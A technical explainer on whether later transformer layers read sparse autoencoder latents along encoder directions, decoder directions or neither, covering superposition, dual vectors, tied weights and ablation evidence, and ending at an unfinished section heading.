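# Do later layers read sparse autoencoder features along encoder directions, decoder directions or neither?

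## What are the encoder and decoder directions, and what does it mean for a later layer to read one?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a wide neural network with one hidden layer that researchers train on a language model's internal activations. Each activation is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that mean little individually. The SAE breaks it into a few active parts, and researchers hope each part stands for something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a grammatical role. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse engineer the computations inside neural networks.

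Each hidden unit of an SAE is called a latent and has two vectors. The encoder direction determines when the latent switches on, and the decoder direction is what the latent contributes when the SAE rebuilds the activation. Both vectors lie in the same space as the model's activations, but the model doesn't necessarily use either direction, because the SAE is trained after the model and plays no part in how it runs. How later layers use an activation depends on their own input weights, which might line up with the decoder directions, the encoder directions or neither.

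### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector and pass it through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between token positions, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the vector at each position as a residual stream, the sum of the original token embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. A layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map, which computes dot products with the stream vector, and adds its output vector back through another. Researchers call the first operation reading and the second writing.

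An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by 100 to 1. The stream also has no natural axes. If you rotated it and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically. There is therefore no special reason to expect a single coordinate to be meaningful, so interpreting the stream requires looking for meaningful directions.

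### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sets out in detail the usual hypothesis that every feature has a direction and the activation is a weighted sum of the directions of the features present. A space of D dimensions has room for only D mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with D. In superposition, the model uses this extra room to represent more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap.

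When feature directions are not orthogonal, features can interfere with each other, meaning that one feature produces a false signal when a component reads another. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three unit vectors in a plane at 120° to one another, so any two have a dot product of −½. If the first feature is present with value 1 and the others are absent, a dot product along the second direction gives −½ instead of the correct 0. A ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, would remove this particular error. Sparsity also helps, because features that are rarely present rarely interfere with each other.

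A feature in superposition can have two vectors even without an SAE. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the representation vector, which carries the feature in the activation, from the probe vector, whose dot product with the activation recovers the feature's value. For accurate recovery, a feature's probe vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' representation vectors, but it need not equal the feature's own representation vector. A feature's "true" direction could therefore mean either vector, and a probe vector that would recover the feature in theory need not appear anywhere in the model's weights.

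### The two directions of a latent

The SAE equations, written as in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), are

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the activation, z holds one number per latent, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The SAE has many more latents than x has dimensions, and the function σ keeps most entries of z at zero on any one input. Row i of W_enc is latent i's encoder direction, e_i, and column i of W_dec is its decoder direction, d_i. When σ is a ReLU, the first equation becomes z_i = ReLU(e_i·x + b_i), where b_i is entry i of b_enc. The second equation makes x̂ the sum of the vectors z_i d_i, plus a constant b_dec.

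Training adjusts the encoder and decoder matrices together. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a baseline that minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents. The paper's own variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents on each input. In both versions, e_i affects the loss only by helping to determine z_i, which multiplies d_i in the reconstruction. Neither loss has a term that directly rewards similarity between e_i and d_i. However, Gao and colleagues initialise the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, which helps prevent latents that never activate. This means e_i and d_i start as the same vector and may diverge during training, so any resemblance between them at the end could be partly due to the initialisation.

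The lengths of e_i and d_i are arbitrary because, with a ReLU, doubling e_i and its bias while halving d_i leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Comparisons between these vectors, or between them and the model's weights, therefore have to use angles. Researchers usually report these as cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for orthogonal ones.

The names for these directions can be misleading. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, treat a latent as a pair of vectors, an encoder column that "reads from" the residual stream and a decoder row that "writes into" it. (They write activations as rows, which swaps rows and columns.) That is a fair description of an SAE spliced into a model, but there the SAE does the reading, rather than a later layer. Work on vision networks can even reverse the names. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs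 to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), the "decoding directions" correspond to an SAE's encoder and the "encoding directions" to its decoder.

### Read directions

A model component's read direction, r, is a vector of its input weights. The component takes the dot product of r with the activation, x. The simplest case is an MLP neuron, which computes r·x, adds a bias and applies an activation function, so r is the neuron's row in the input matrix. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes each feature's vector from its "read-off vector" and shows how neurons in theoretical networks can compute logical combinations of features by using read-off vectors as input weights. In the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, each token's row is also a read direction.

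Read directions are harder to define for attention heads. A head uses its query, key and value weights to project the stream into a small space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. The axes of that space are arbitrary, so a single row of the query matrix W_Q is not a privileged read direction. But if the key vector k of one earlier token is fixed, the head's attention score for that token is (W_Qᵀk)·x, up to a constant scale, so W_Qᵀk is a read direction in the full stream. Similarly, the key weights give a read direction for each fixed query, and the value weights give one for each direction of the value vector that the head passes on.

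Before each of these reads, the model applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the activation's entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Elhage et al. (2021) point out that everything except the division can be folded into the weights that follow, and the relevant r is the one after folding. The division rescales r·x by an amount that depends on the whole activation. This doesn't change the direction of r, so angles are preserved. Magnitudes are preserved only approximately, because changing one part of the activation changes the divisor for every other part.

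Many questions concern a longer stretch of network, such as everything between layer 10 and the score of some token. That stretch is nonlinear and has no single weight vector. The usual substitute is the gradient. If g(x) is the quantity of interest, then for a small change δ

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x)·δ

and ∇g(x) does locally what r does for a neuron. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, use it in this way, with the model's prediction loss as g: they take dot products of the gradient with the decoder directions to estimate what would happen if each latent were off. The substitute has a cost. A neuron's weights are the same on every input, whereas the gradient changes with x, so a match between ∇g(x) and some SAE direction on one prompt need not hold on the next.

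### Responding to a write and reading along it

Write ε for the reconstruction error x − x̂. Then x is the sum of the vectors z_i d_i, plus b_dec, plus ε. Taking the dot product of both sides with r gives

r·x = Σ z_i (r·d_i) + r·b_dec + r·ε

which splits a component's input into one contribution per active latent, a constant and a remainder. Shi and colleagues divide a linear readout in almost the same way, into signal, cross-talk and residual, but their formula uses the true feature directions. The one above uses whatever directions an SAE has learned. It would hold for a dictionary of random vectors, because ε absorbs anything the latents leave out. The formula is bookkeeping and cannot show that the latents are units of the model's computation.

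The last term can matter even when the reconstruction is good. Training makes ε short on average, but the component is affected only by how far ε extends along r, so a short error in that direction can outweigh all the latents combined, while a long error orthogonal to r has no effect. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that squared error allocates an SAE's capacity by distance in activation space, which does not measure whether a given quantity can still be predicted from the reconstruction.

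The formula helps separate two claims that people often confuse. A component responds to what latent i writes if r·d_i is large, and it reads along the latent's decoder direction if r is parallel to d_i. The second claim implies the first, but r·d_i can be large even when r is far from parallel to d_i.

Suppose that a hundred decoder directions of length 1 are orthogonal to each other, and that a neuron's input weights r are their sum. Then r·d_i = 1 for each latent, so removing one that is active at strength 5 lowers the neuron's input by 5. But r has length 10, so its cosine with each d_i is only 0.1. In a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, that is still about six times the typical cosine between two random directions, which is 1/64. The neuron's alignment with each of the hundred latents would therefore be clear in a statistical test, even though the neuron reads along none of them.

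Many of the obvious experiments test only the first claim. Liu and Deng multiply a decoder direction by the next layer's query or key weights, which gives values of r·d_i. Ablation removes a latent's contribution z_i d_i from the stream, which changes a component's input by −z_i (r·d_i), apart from the effect on normalisation. Steering adds a multiple of d_i to the stream to change the model's behaviour, and its effect on the component's input depends on the same dot product. All three can show that a later component is sensitive to d_i, but not that d_i is the direction the component reads.

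The encoder direction is further still from the model. It does not appear in the formula at all, except through z_i. Gradient descent shaped e_i to serve a particular decoder under a particular sparsity rule, and the language model runs the same whether or not e_i exists. An encoder direction is at most a guess at some r. (The guess has more behind it in a transcoder, a sparse network trained to predict a layer's output from its input, since that task involves the layer's own computation.)

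### Three possible answers

Suppose first that later layers read along decoder directions. Then for some components, r is close to a multiple of a single d_i, and closer to it than to e_i. The input to such a component also includes interference from every other active latent j, in proportion to the overlap d_i·d_j, which only the component's bias and activation function can remove. This can work if the overlaps are small. Hänni and colleagues note that almost orthogonal feature vectors can serve as their own read-off vectors.

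If r instead matches an encoder direction, so that r = c e_i for some constant c, then r·x = c(e_i·x) for every activation x, including those the SAE reconstructs badly. The component's input is then proportional to the latent's before either applies its threshold, so anything in x that distorts the latent's input also distorts the component's. Reading this way might help a model because, under superposition, the best vector for detecting a feature is generally not the one that represents it in the activation.

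The remaining possibility is that later layers read along neither the encoder nor the decoder directions. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that an SAE fitted to activations alone tends to find features of the activations, which describe their statistics, rather than features of the model, which its computations use. One of its examples is a model that represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and whose later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents will give one to each kind of object, because one active latent per input is sparser than two. Suppose the first axis is colour (blue +1, red −1) and the second is shape (square +1, circle −1). The blue-square latent then has a decoder direction along (1, 1), and an encoder along (1, 1) fires only on blue squares.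 A later neuron that reads colour has the read direction r = (1, 0), whose cosine with both directions is 0.71. The neuron responds positively to the two blue latents and negatively to the two red ones, and its read direction matches none of the SAE's encoder or decoder directions.

Writing d_i into the stream changes a component's input whenever r·d_i is not zero. This can happen under all three answers, so showing that a latent matters is not enough to tell them apart. It happens if r is parallel to d_i, for the neuron that reads colour, and if r is parallel to e_i and e_i·d_i is positive, as one would expect of a latent that detects what it writes. The answers can be distinguished by comparing the effects of activation changes of equal length, since the change along r moves r·x the most. If the decoder answer is right, a change along d_i should affect the component's input more than one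 along e_i, and if the encoder answer is right, the reverse should hold. If neither is right, some third direction should have a larger effect than both. When e_i and d_i are nearly parallel, the encoder and decoder answers coincide and no such test can separate them. Because each component has its own weights, the right answer can also differ between two neurons in the same layer.

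## Why would the best direction for detecting a feature differ from the direction in which it is written?

In superposition, feature directions overlap, so the best vector for detecting a feature may lean away from the directions of neighbouring features. If feature directions never overlapped, the same vector could write and detect a feature equally well. The same geometry applies to a neuron in the model whose output depends on whether the feature is present.

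### Two overlapping features

Suppose a model represents two features in a plane, with directions d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their dot product is 0.6. When both features are present at strength 1, the activation is x = d₁ + d₂ = (1.6, 0.8). Reading the first feature along its own direction gives d₁·x = 1.6, which is 0.6 too high. If only the second feature is present, the same reading gives 0.6 instead of 0.

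The dot product of r₁ = (1, −0.75) with d₁ is 1, and with d₂ it is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so r₁·x = 1 however strong the second feature becomes. This r₁ is the dual vector of d₁, the vector whose dot product is 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with the directions of the other active features. The cosine between r₁ and d₁ is 0.8, an angle of about 37°.

The dual vector would be a poor choice for writing. A decoder that added r₁ in place of d₁ would rebuild x as (1.6, 0.05), losing almost all of the second coordinate. The dual is also more sensitive to noise when used as a detector. Because r₁ has length 1.25, random noise in the activation disturbs r₁·x by 25% more than it disturbs d₁·x. For two directions of length 1 with overlap c, the cosine between a direction and its dual is √(1 − c²), and the dual's length is 1/√(1 − c²). At an overlap of 0.95, the dual is more than three times as long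 as the original, so cancelling the neighbour exactly may add more error from noise than it removes from interference.

The second feature's dual is (0, 1.25), and its cosine with r₁ is −0.6, which is the negative of the 0.6 cosine between the two feature directions. The same sign reversal holds for any pair.

### More features than dimensions

If the directions d_1, …, d_n of n features are linearly independent and form the columns of a matrix M, their dual vectors r_1, …, r_n are the rows of the pseudo-inverse M⁺ = (MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ. Entry (i, j) of M⁺M is r_i·d_j, and M⁺M is the identity matrix, so each r_i has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's direction and 0 with every other. Each r_i points along the component of d_i orthogonal to the span of the other directions.

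This breaks down when n exceeds the number of dimensions, D. The matrix of dot products between any detectors and the features has rank at most D, while the n × n identity has rank n, so the two can't be equal. The pseudo-inverse still exists (by a different formula), but the average of r_i·d_i is at most D/n, or 1/16 for 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions. Any small set of active features still has exact duals if their directions are linearly independent. But each set needs its own duals, and an encoder direction or a neuron's weights are the same on every input.

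If we add a third feature, d₃ = (0.6, −0.8), to the plane, the vector r₁ that cancelled the second feature responds more strongly to the third feature than to the first, since r₁·d₃ = 1.2 and r₁·d₁ = 1. Any vector that gives 1 on d₁ has the form (1, b), and its responses to d₂ and d₃ add up to 1.2 whatever b is. The two responses are equal when b = 0, which gives d₁ itself.

A threshold has to remove the remaining interference. ReLU(d₁·x − 0.6) is 0.4 when only the first feature is present, and 0 when only the second or only the third is. If the second and third appear together without the first, the output is wrongly 0.6, so the scheme works only if features are sparse enough that this rarely happens. If the third feature is much rarer than the second, tilting the detector some way towards r₁ is worthwhile despite an occasional large error.

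The two directions differ substantially only when there is some unevenness among the features, such as a cluster of similar features or a few features that are far more active than the rest. Having more features than dimensions is not enough by itself. For the three vectors at 120° in the previous section, the rows of the pseudo-inverse are the original vectors multiplied by ⅔, so the best linear detector for each feature is parallel to the feature. The same is true of any set of directions spread evenly enough that MMᵀ is a multiple of the identity, and a very large set of random directions comes close.

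### Filters and patterns

A statistical version of the argument takes this unevenness into account. Write the activation as x = z d + n, where z is the feature's value, d is its direction and n is everything else. Suppose that z is uncorrelated with n, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of x. The linear detector with the smallest mean squared error is then

r ∝ Σ⁻¹ d

and, going the other way, d ∝ Σ r. The two vectors are parallel only if d is an eigenvector of Σ, as it always is when activations vary equally in all directions.

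Haufe and colleagues (2014) made this point about brain imaging in *On the Interpretation of Weight Vectors of Linear Models in Multivariate Neuroimaging*. They call r a filter and d a pattern, and warn against reading a filter as a map of where the signal is. A filter can put a large weight on a sensor that carries no signal, in order to subtract noise which that sensor measures. The same happens in the two-feature example, where the first feature adds nothing to the second coordinate but r₁ gives that coordinate a weight of −0.75.

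To see how much the statistics matter, let the second feature have variance s and add noise of variance τ² in every direction. The best detector for the first feature becomes

r ∝ d₁ − [0.6 s / (s + τ²)] d₂

Without noise, r is the dual vector, and its cosine with d₁ is 0.8. If s = τ², r is proportional to (0.82, −0.24) and the cosine rises to 0.96. As the second feature gets rarer or fainter, r approaches d₁. The feature directions are the same in all these cases, so the angle between a detector and its feature depends on the data as well as on the model's geometry.

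The distinction also affects how researchers estimate directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists a linear probe, a projection onto a difference of means and a latent's activation as possible detectors of a concept, and treats how to estimate the concept's direction as a separate question. A linear probe is a classifier trained to detect the concept, so its direction tends towards the filter. A difference of means is the average activation with the concept present minus the average with it absent, which is proportional to the pattern under the assumptions above. If other features tend to occur with the concept, the difference of means also includes part of their directions.

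A neuron that responds to a feature is subject to the same interference as an SAE latent, which can make a direction other than d better for both. The neuron's weights and the latent's encoder direction may differ from d in different ways, because training adjusts the neuron's weights to improve the model's predictions but adjusts the encoder to reconstruct the whole activation from a few latents. The neuron's weights therefore don't need to remove interference that doesn't affect the model's predictions.

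### When a feature's own direction is good enough

Hänni and colleagues call a set of features ε-linearly represented if each feature has a read-off vector whose dot product with the activation vector is within ε of the feature's true value (0 or 1) on every input. This is stricter than the usual requirement that some plane separates activations with the feature from those without it. Two features can each meet the usual requirement even though no MLP layer can make "both are present" separable in its output. If the features are ε-linearly represented with a small enough ε, an MLP layer can do this with two neurons that use the read-off vectors as input weights. The paper also considers a looser definition that applies a ReLU to the dot product, so that negative interference adds no error, and requires only a small average error.

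If feature vectors are almost orthogonal, each feature can be read along its own vector, because the total interference from the other features is small. Suppose all the feature vectors have length 1, no two overlap by more than μ, and at most s features are present, each at strength 1. Then reading feature k along its vector d_k gives an error of at most sμ.

Under this condition, it makes little difference whether a later layer reads along the encoder or the decoder direction. If 50 other active features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 50/4,096 of the squared length of d_k lies in their span, so the cosine between d_k and its exact dual is about 0.994. An experiment on a real model is unlikely to tell those two vectors apart.

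Even then, a neuron need not read along any single feature's direction. Hänni and colleagues construct a network that computes the logical AND of every pair of features, in which each neuron takes input from a random subset of the features. When the features are in superposition, the neuron's input weights are the sum of the read-off vectors for its subset, so even an SAE that recovered every feature perfectly would not contain the neuron's read direction. The neuron in the previous section was similar, since it responded to a hundred latents but read along none of them.

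### Tied and untied weights

Early SAEs for language models used tied weights, meaning that the encoder and decoder shared one set of vectors. One argument for this was that a model presumably extracts a feature by taking a dot product along the feature's direction, so a tied SAE would be closer to what an MLP does. This argument assumes that later layers read along decoder directions. But a neuron can just as easily subtract a multiple of the dot product along a second feature's direction, which removes interference when the two directions overlap.

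Another argument for tied weights was that ablating a tied latent, by subtracting z_i d_i, brings its reading on the edited activation to zero (ignoring biases). But this requires only that e_i·d_i = 1, which is also true of dual vectors. In the two-feature example, the tied latent fires at 1.6, and subtracting 1.6 d₁ from x leaves (0, 0.8). The dual latent fires at 1, and subtracting d₁ leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly d₂. Each latent reads zero after its own ablation, but ablating the tied one also removes part of the second feature.

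In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained SAEs with separate encoder and decoder weights on a one-layer transformer. They found that latents with similar decoder directions had encoder directions offset in a way that reduced crosstalk. In his replication, *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda measured a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between each latent's encoder and decoder directions, which he took as evidence that the two do different things and should not be tied. Most SAEs since then have had untied weights.

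However, a low cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions doesn't show that the encoder has become a better detector. An untied SAE can also reduce its loss in ways that make individual latents less accurate. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the true features are orthogonal, so there is no interference to cancel, yet an untied SAE still shows feature absorption (a general latent fails to fire on inputs where a more specific latent already represents its direction). Tying the encoder and decoder weights fixes this in that setting.

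### How far apart the two directions are in practice

The gap between encoder and decoder directions varies widely between SAEs. Liu and Deng measured it in two public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2-9B and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1-8B. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on embeddings of scientific abstracts. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, compared more than 600 SAEs from seven families and reported the gap as angles, which the table converts to cosines. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, gave a figure for a group of layer-6 latents in Pythia-160M.

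For scale, the last column shows how much a latent would have to overlap with a single neighbour for an exact dual vector to produce the measured cosine.

| Source | SAE | Encoder–decoder cosine | Equivalent overlap with one neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda's replication | One-layer transformer | 0.5 (median) | 0.87 |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma Scope, most layers | about 0.8 (mean) | 0.6 |
| Liu and Deng | Gemma Scope, early layers | about 0.55 (mean) | 0.84 |
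| O'Neill and colleagues | Text embeddings | 0.57 (mean) | 0.82 |
| Zhang and Wang | Seven SAE families | 0.64 to 0.91 (medians) | 0.77 to 0.41 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Pythia-160M, selected latents | 0.94 (median) | 0.34 |

For Llama Scope, Liu and Deng report cosines well below the Gemma values at every depth. The 0.94 comes from a selected group of latents in one layer, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the dictionary. High values also call for some caution because some SAEs start training with the encoder equal to the transposed decoder (see the previous section).

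Almost all of these figures are far below the 0.994 expected for 50 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, so superposition of evenly spread features cannot account for them. Either the feature directions are clustered, or something other than interference is making the encoder direction differ from the decoder direction.

Some evidence supports crowding as an explanation. O'Neill and colleagues found that latents whose decoder directions lie close to another latent's tend to have lower encoder–decoder cosines, as the dual-vector account predicts, though they describe the correlation as slight. A stronger correlation might be too much to expect, because similarity to the closest neighbour is a crude measure of crowding. The best detection direction also depends on many weaker overlaps and on how often each neighbour is active.

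In Zhang and Wang's results, latents with similar decoder directions have less similar encoder directions on average. Among pairs of latents whose decoder directions have a cosine of at least 0.7, the average encoder cosine is 0.43 for the quarter of latents that contribute most to total activation and 0.66 for the others. One pair in an SAE for Pythia-160M has a decoder cosine of 0.74 but an encoder cosine of 0.21. Tied weights would make the encoder cosine 0.74 as well, and exact duals of the two decoder directions in isolation would make it −0.74. The measured value lies between these, as it would if the encoders cancelled only part of the overlap between the decoder directions.

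The encoders in that pair may differ for a reason other than interference. One latent fires on "the" and the other on possessives such as "whose", and in a sample where they fired 316 and 57 times, they fired together only 7 times. Zhang and Wang interpret them as two latents that detect different contexts but write in the same direction. On that interpretation, the encoders differ because the latents have different triggers, and neither is a cleaner detector of a common feature. We can't tell from the cosines alone whether the encoders differ for this reason or to reduce crosstalk.

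Liu and Deng argue that encoder and decoder directions carry different information. They multiply encoder directions by the token embedding matrix and decoder directions by the unembedding matrix, then count the latents whose directions match a coherent cluster of tokens. In Gemma-2-9B, the shares are 25.2% for encoders and 25.6% for decoders. In Llama-3.1-8B, they are 8.9% and 20.8%, with the encoder matches concentrated in early layers and the decoder matches in late ones. But Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, while Llama 3.1 uses two different ones, so the contrast in Llama may reflect the difference between its matrices more than any difference between encoder and decoder directions.

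O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a model that turns a text into a single vector. No later layer reads that vector, because it is the end of the computation, yet the encoder and decoder directions have a mean cosine similarity of only 0.57. A large gap between the two directions can therefore arise for reasons unrelated to later layers, so finding one in a language model is not evidence that the model reads along encoder directions.

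### Does the mean activation explain the gap?

Zhang and Wang offer a different explanation, which starts from the fact that transformer activations cluster around a dominant mean direction. They argue that if an encoder direction were within, say, 40° of this mean, the latent would fire on nearly every input and violate the sparsity constraint. Encoder directions therefore have to be almost orthogonal to the mean, and the median angles Zhang and Wang measured are between 88° and 93°. They conclude that encoder directions cannot reliably align with semantic features, and that the mismatch with the decoder is "natural and benign" because the two directions do different jobs.

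The paper's measurements undermine this explanation, because the decoder directions are also nearly orthogonal to the mean, with median angles between 90° and 94°. Two vectors orthogonal to the mean can still be parallel to each other, since the constraint removes only one dimension out of hundreds. Even the smallest encoder angle and the largest decoder angle together imply only that the two vectors are at least 6° apart, but the gap to be explained is 24° to 50°. An angle near 90° also needs no special cause, because a random direction in the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M's residual stream is typically within about 2° of orthogonal to any given vector.

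The link between a latent's encoder direction and its firing rate is also doubtful. The Kempner Institute's *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* points out that latents in ReLU SAEs, and in JumpReLU SAEs (which use a learned threshold), fire on half-spaces. The encoder direction sets the tilt of the boundary, but the bias or threshold sets its position. Training can therefore make a latent fire less often by moving the boundary, without turning the encoder. In TopK SAEs, latents compete for a fixed number of places, but a bias can still offset a constant advantage. Zhang and Wang's SAE equations also subtract the decoder bias from the activation before encoding it, which could remove much of the mean.

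The text embeddings provide another check, because O'Neill and colleagues normalised them to zero mean and unit variance before training their SAEs. The gap still appeared. If they took the mean over the whole collection of abstracts, the SAEs had no dominant mean direction to avoid.

A weaker version of the argument may hold. If activations vary a lot along the mean direction, the formula r ∝ Σ⁻¹d reduces the detector's component along it. That would turn a latent's encoder away from its decoder, but only if the decoder had a sizeable component along the mean direction, and the median angles suggest that most decoders don't.

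Whether the mismatch is benign depends on its cause. A gap that comes from cancelling interference makes a latent more accurate, while one that comes from absorption makes it miss cases it should detect. Zhang and Wang need the mismatch to be benign only to justify measuring redundancy between latents by their decoder directions. They argue in part that sparsity already removes redundant encoders, because two latents with the same encoder direction would fire together, so the SAE could merge them and lower its loss.

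Training doesn't always find the best direction for detecting each feature. Nanda's SAE contained a cluster of latents that very rarely fired. They had almost the same encoder direction but different decoder directions, and 95% of them fired at once on one input. The shared direction also appeared with other random seeds. Nanda took this as a sign that it reflects something real in the model, but could not work out what it represented.

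## Do later layers respond to what the decoder writes?

Later layers do respond to what many latents write, and one can often predict from the model's weights which tokens or attention heads a latent will affect. Liu and Deng provide the most direct evidence. They use the weights to select latents that should have a particular effect, then remove each latent's contribution from the residual stream and measure what changes. The results show that r·d_i is large for these latents, where r is a read direction of some later component, but not that r is parallel to d_i.

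### Predicting effects from the weights

Before running the model on any text, Liu and Deng multiply each latent's vectors by four of the model's weight matrices:

- The encoder direction times the token embedding matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score means that the token's embedding tends to switch the latent on.
- The decoder direction times the unembedding matrix also gives a score for every token. A high score means that writing d_i should raise that token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability.
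- The decoder direction times the query weights of a head in the next layer estimates how the latent changes what its own token position attends to.
- The decoder direction times the head's key weights estimates how the latent changes the attention that later positions pay to it.

They call a latent semantic if a few tokens dominate its scores and its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and embeddings. One example from layer 27 of Gemma-2-9B has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top ten. Llama-3-70B-Instruct labelled each token list as coherent or not, using only the list, and its labels mostly matched this classification (Cohen's κ of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

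For attention, the method treats every latent in the dictionary as a possible query and a possible key. A latent is a query specialist if, in at least one head, it would give more than 95% of its attention to ten other latents. It is a key hub if the ten latents that attend to it most would give it more than 25% of their attention on average. About 54% of latents in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists and 6% are key hubs, compared with 10% and under 1% in Llama-3.1-8B. These figures assume that thousands of latents compete for attention at once, but only a small fraction of them fire on any real token. Ablation can test whether the predictions hold on real text.

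### What ablation shows

Liu and Deng ablate each latent on the text where it fires most strongly, by subtracting z_i d_i from the stream. For semantic latents and query specialists, they cut the text off at the token where the latent peaks. For key hubs, they keep the whole text, because a hub has an effect only when later tokens attend to it.

Each latent has a control latent from the same layer that fails the relevant criteria, fires at the same position in the same text and has a decoder vector that differs in length by at most 5%. The table shows the range of medians across layers of Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 100 pairs per layer.

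| Latents removed | Effect measured | Median effect | Median for controls | Pairs where the effect exceeds the control's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Change in the logit of the latent's top token | 0.8 to 7.1 | 0.02 to 0.13 | 88–100% |
| Query specialists | KL divergence between the head's attention before and after | 0.010 to 0.246 | 0.00004 to 0.0017 | 93–100% |
| Key hubs | Change in average attention from later tokens | 0.0001 to 0.0029 | 0.00001 to 0.0002 | 88–98% |

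A logit change of 0.8 alters a token's odds by a factor of about 2, and a change of 7.1 by a factor of about 1,200. The 7.1 comes from layer 40 of a 42-layer model, where few layers remain before the unembedding. But the median is still 1.4 at layer 5, where more than 30 later layers process what the decoder writes.

In the median pair, removing a query specialist had 43 to 2,161 times the control's effect, depending on the layer, compared with 9 to 37 times for key hubs. Much of this difference comes from the measure. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in attention scores, so the ratios for query specialists correspond to score changes roughly 7 to 46 times as large as the control's, which is close to the range for key hubs.

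### Limits of the controls

The controls match the tested latent on the length of the decoder vector d_i, but the ablation removes z_i d_i, whose length also depends on the activation z_i. The tested latent is at its peak activation, while the control just happens to fire at the same position. If the control fires at a tenth of the strength, the vector removed is a tenth as long. Liu and Deng describe the two removed vectors as similar in size, but they don't report matching the latents on firing strength.

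The choice of output token also favours the latent under test, because it is the token with the highest score for that latent in the whole vocabulary. A control would usually have less effect on that token even if it affected other tokens just as strongly. The paper also reports the KL divergence over all next tokens, which avoids this problem. The medians ranged from 0.016 to 0.38 for semantic latents and from 0.0001 to 0.005 for controls. The difference in firing strength could still account for part of that gap.

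Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that fire on nearly every example of a task, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. They removed all of a task's latents together and compared the effect with that of removing control latents that fire about as often and as strongly. In one TopK SAE, removing nine latents cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on a task that requires looking up labels defined in the prompt, while removing nine control latents left it at 93.6% on average. Removing the task's latents lowered accuracy more than removing controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, although in the weakest case the accuracies were 95.7% and 98.3%. Firing strength therefore can't fully explain the effects of ablation, at least for groups of latents.

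### Why ablation cannot single out the decoder direction

The controls in these experiments are also latents with their own decoder directions, and removing them often has very little effect. Comparing against them shows that some decoder directions matter more than others for a given output, but not that decoder directions matter more than arbitrary directions of the same length. The next section describes perturbation tests that make this second comparison.

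The ablation also cannot test the encoder direction because, as Liu and Deng point out, by construction it removes what the decoder writes. Multiplying e_i by the same unembedding, query and key weights would be a first step towards comparing the two directions.

The large ratios to the controls also don't show whether later layers read along encoder or decoder directions. In most layers of the Gemma SAEs, the cosine between a latent's encoder and decoder directions averages about 0.8. If a component reads exactly along e_i and the cosine is 0.8, removing a piece of d_i changes the component's input by 80% as much as it would if the component read along d_i. An effect 20 times the control's is therefore compatible with reading along either direction.

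The semantic latents even give some reason to doubt that r is usually parallel to d_i. Each token's row in the unembedding is a read direction, and a semantic latent has high scores for at least ten of them. In the freezer example, the ten tokens' embeddings have an average pairwise cosine of 0.42. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so these are also the read directions, apart from the weights of the final normalisation. For ten vectors with that average cosine, the highest average cosine that any single direction can have with all of them is

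√((1 + 9 × 0.42)/10) ≈ 0.69

Writing the decoder direction raises the logits of a family of tokens, and the model reads each of those tokens along a somewhat different direction. The decoder direction might be parallel to one of the ten rows, but it can't be parallel to most of them.

### What alignment with token embeddings means

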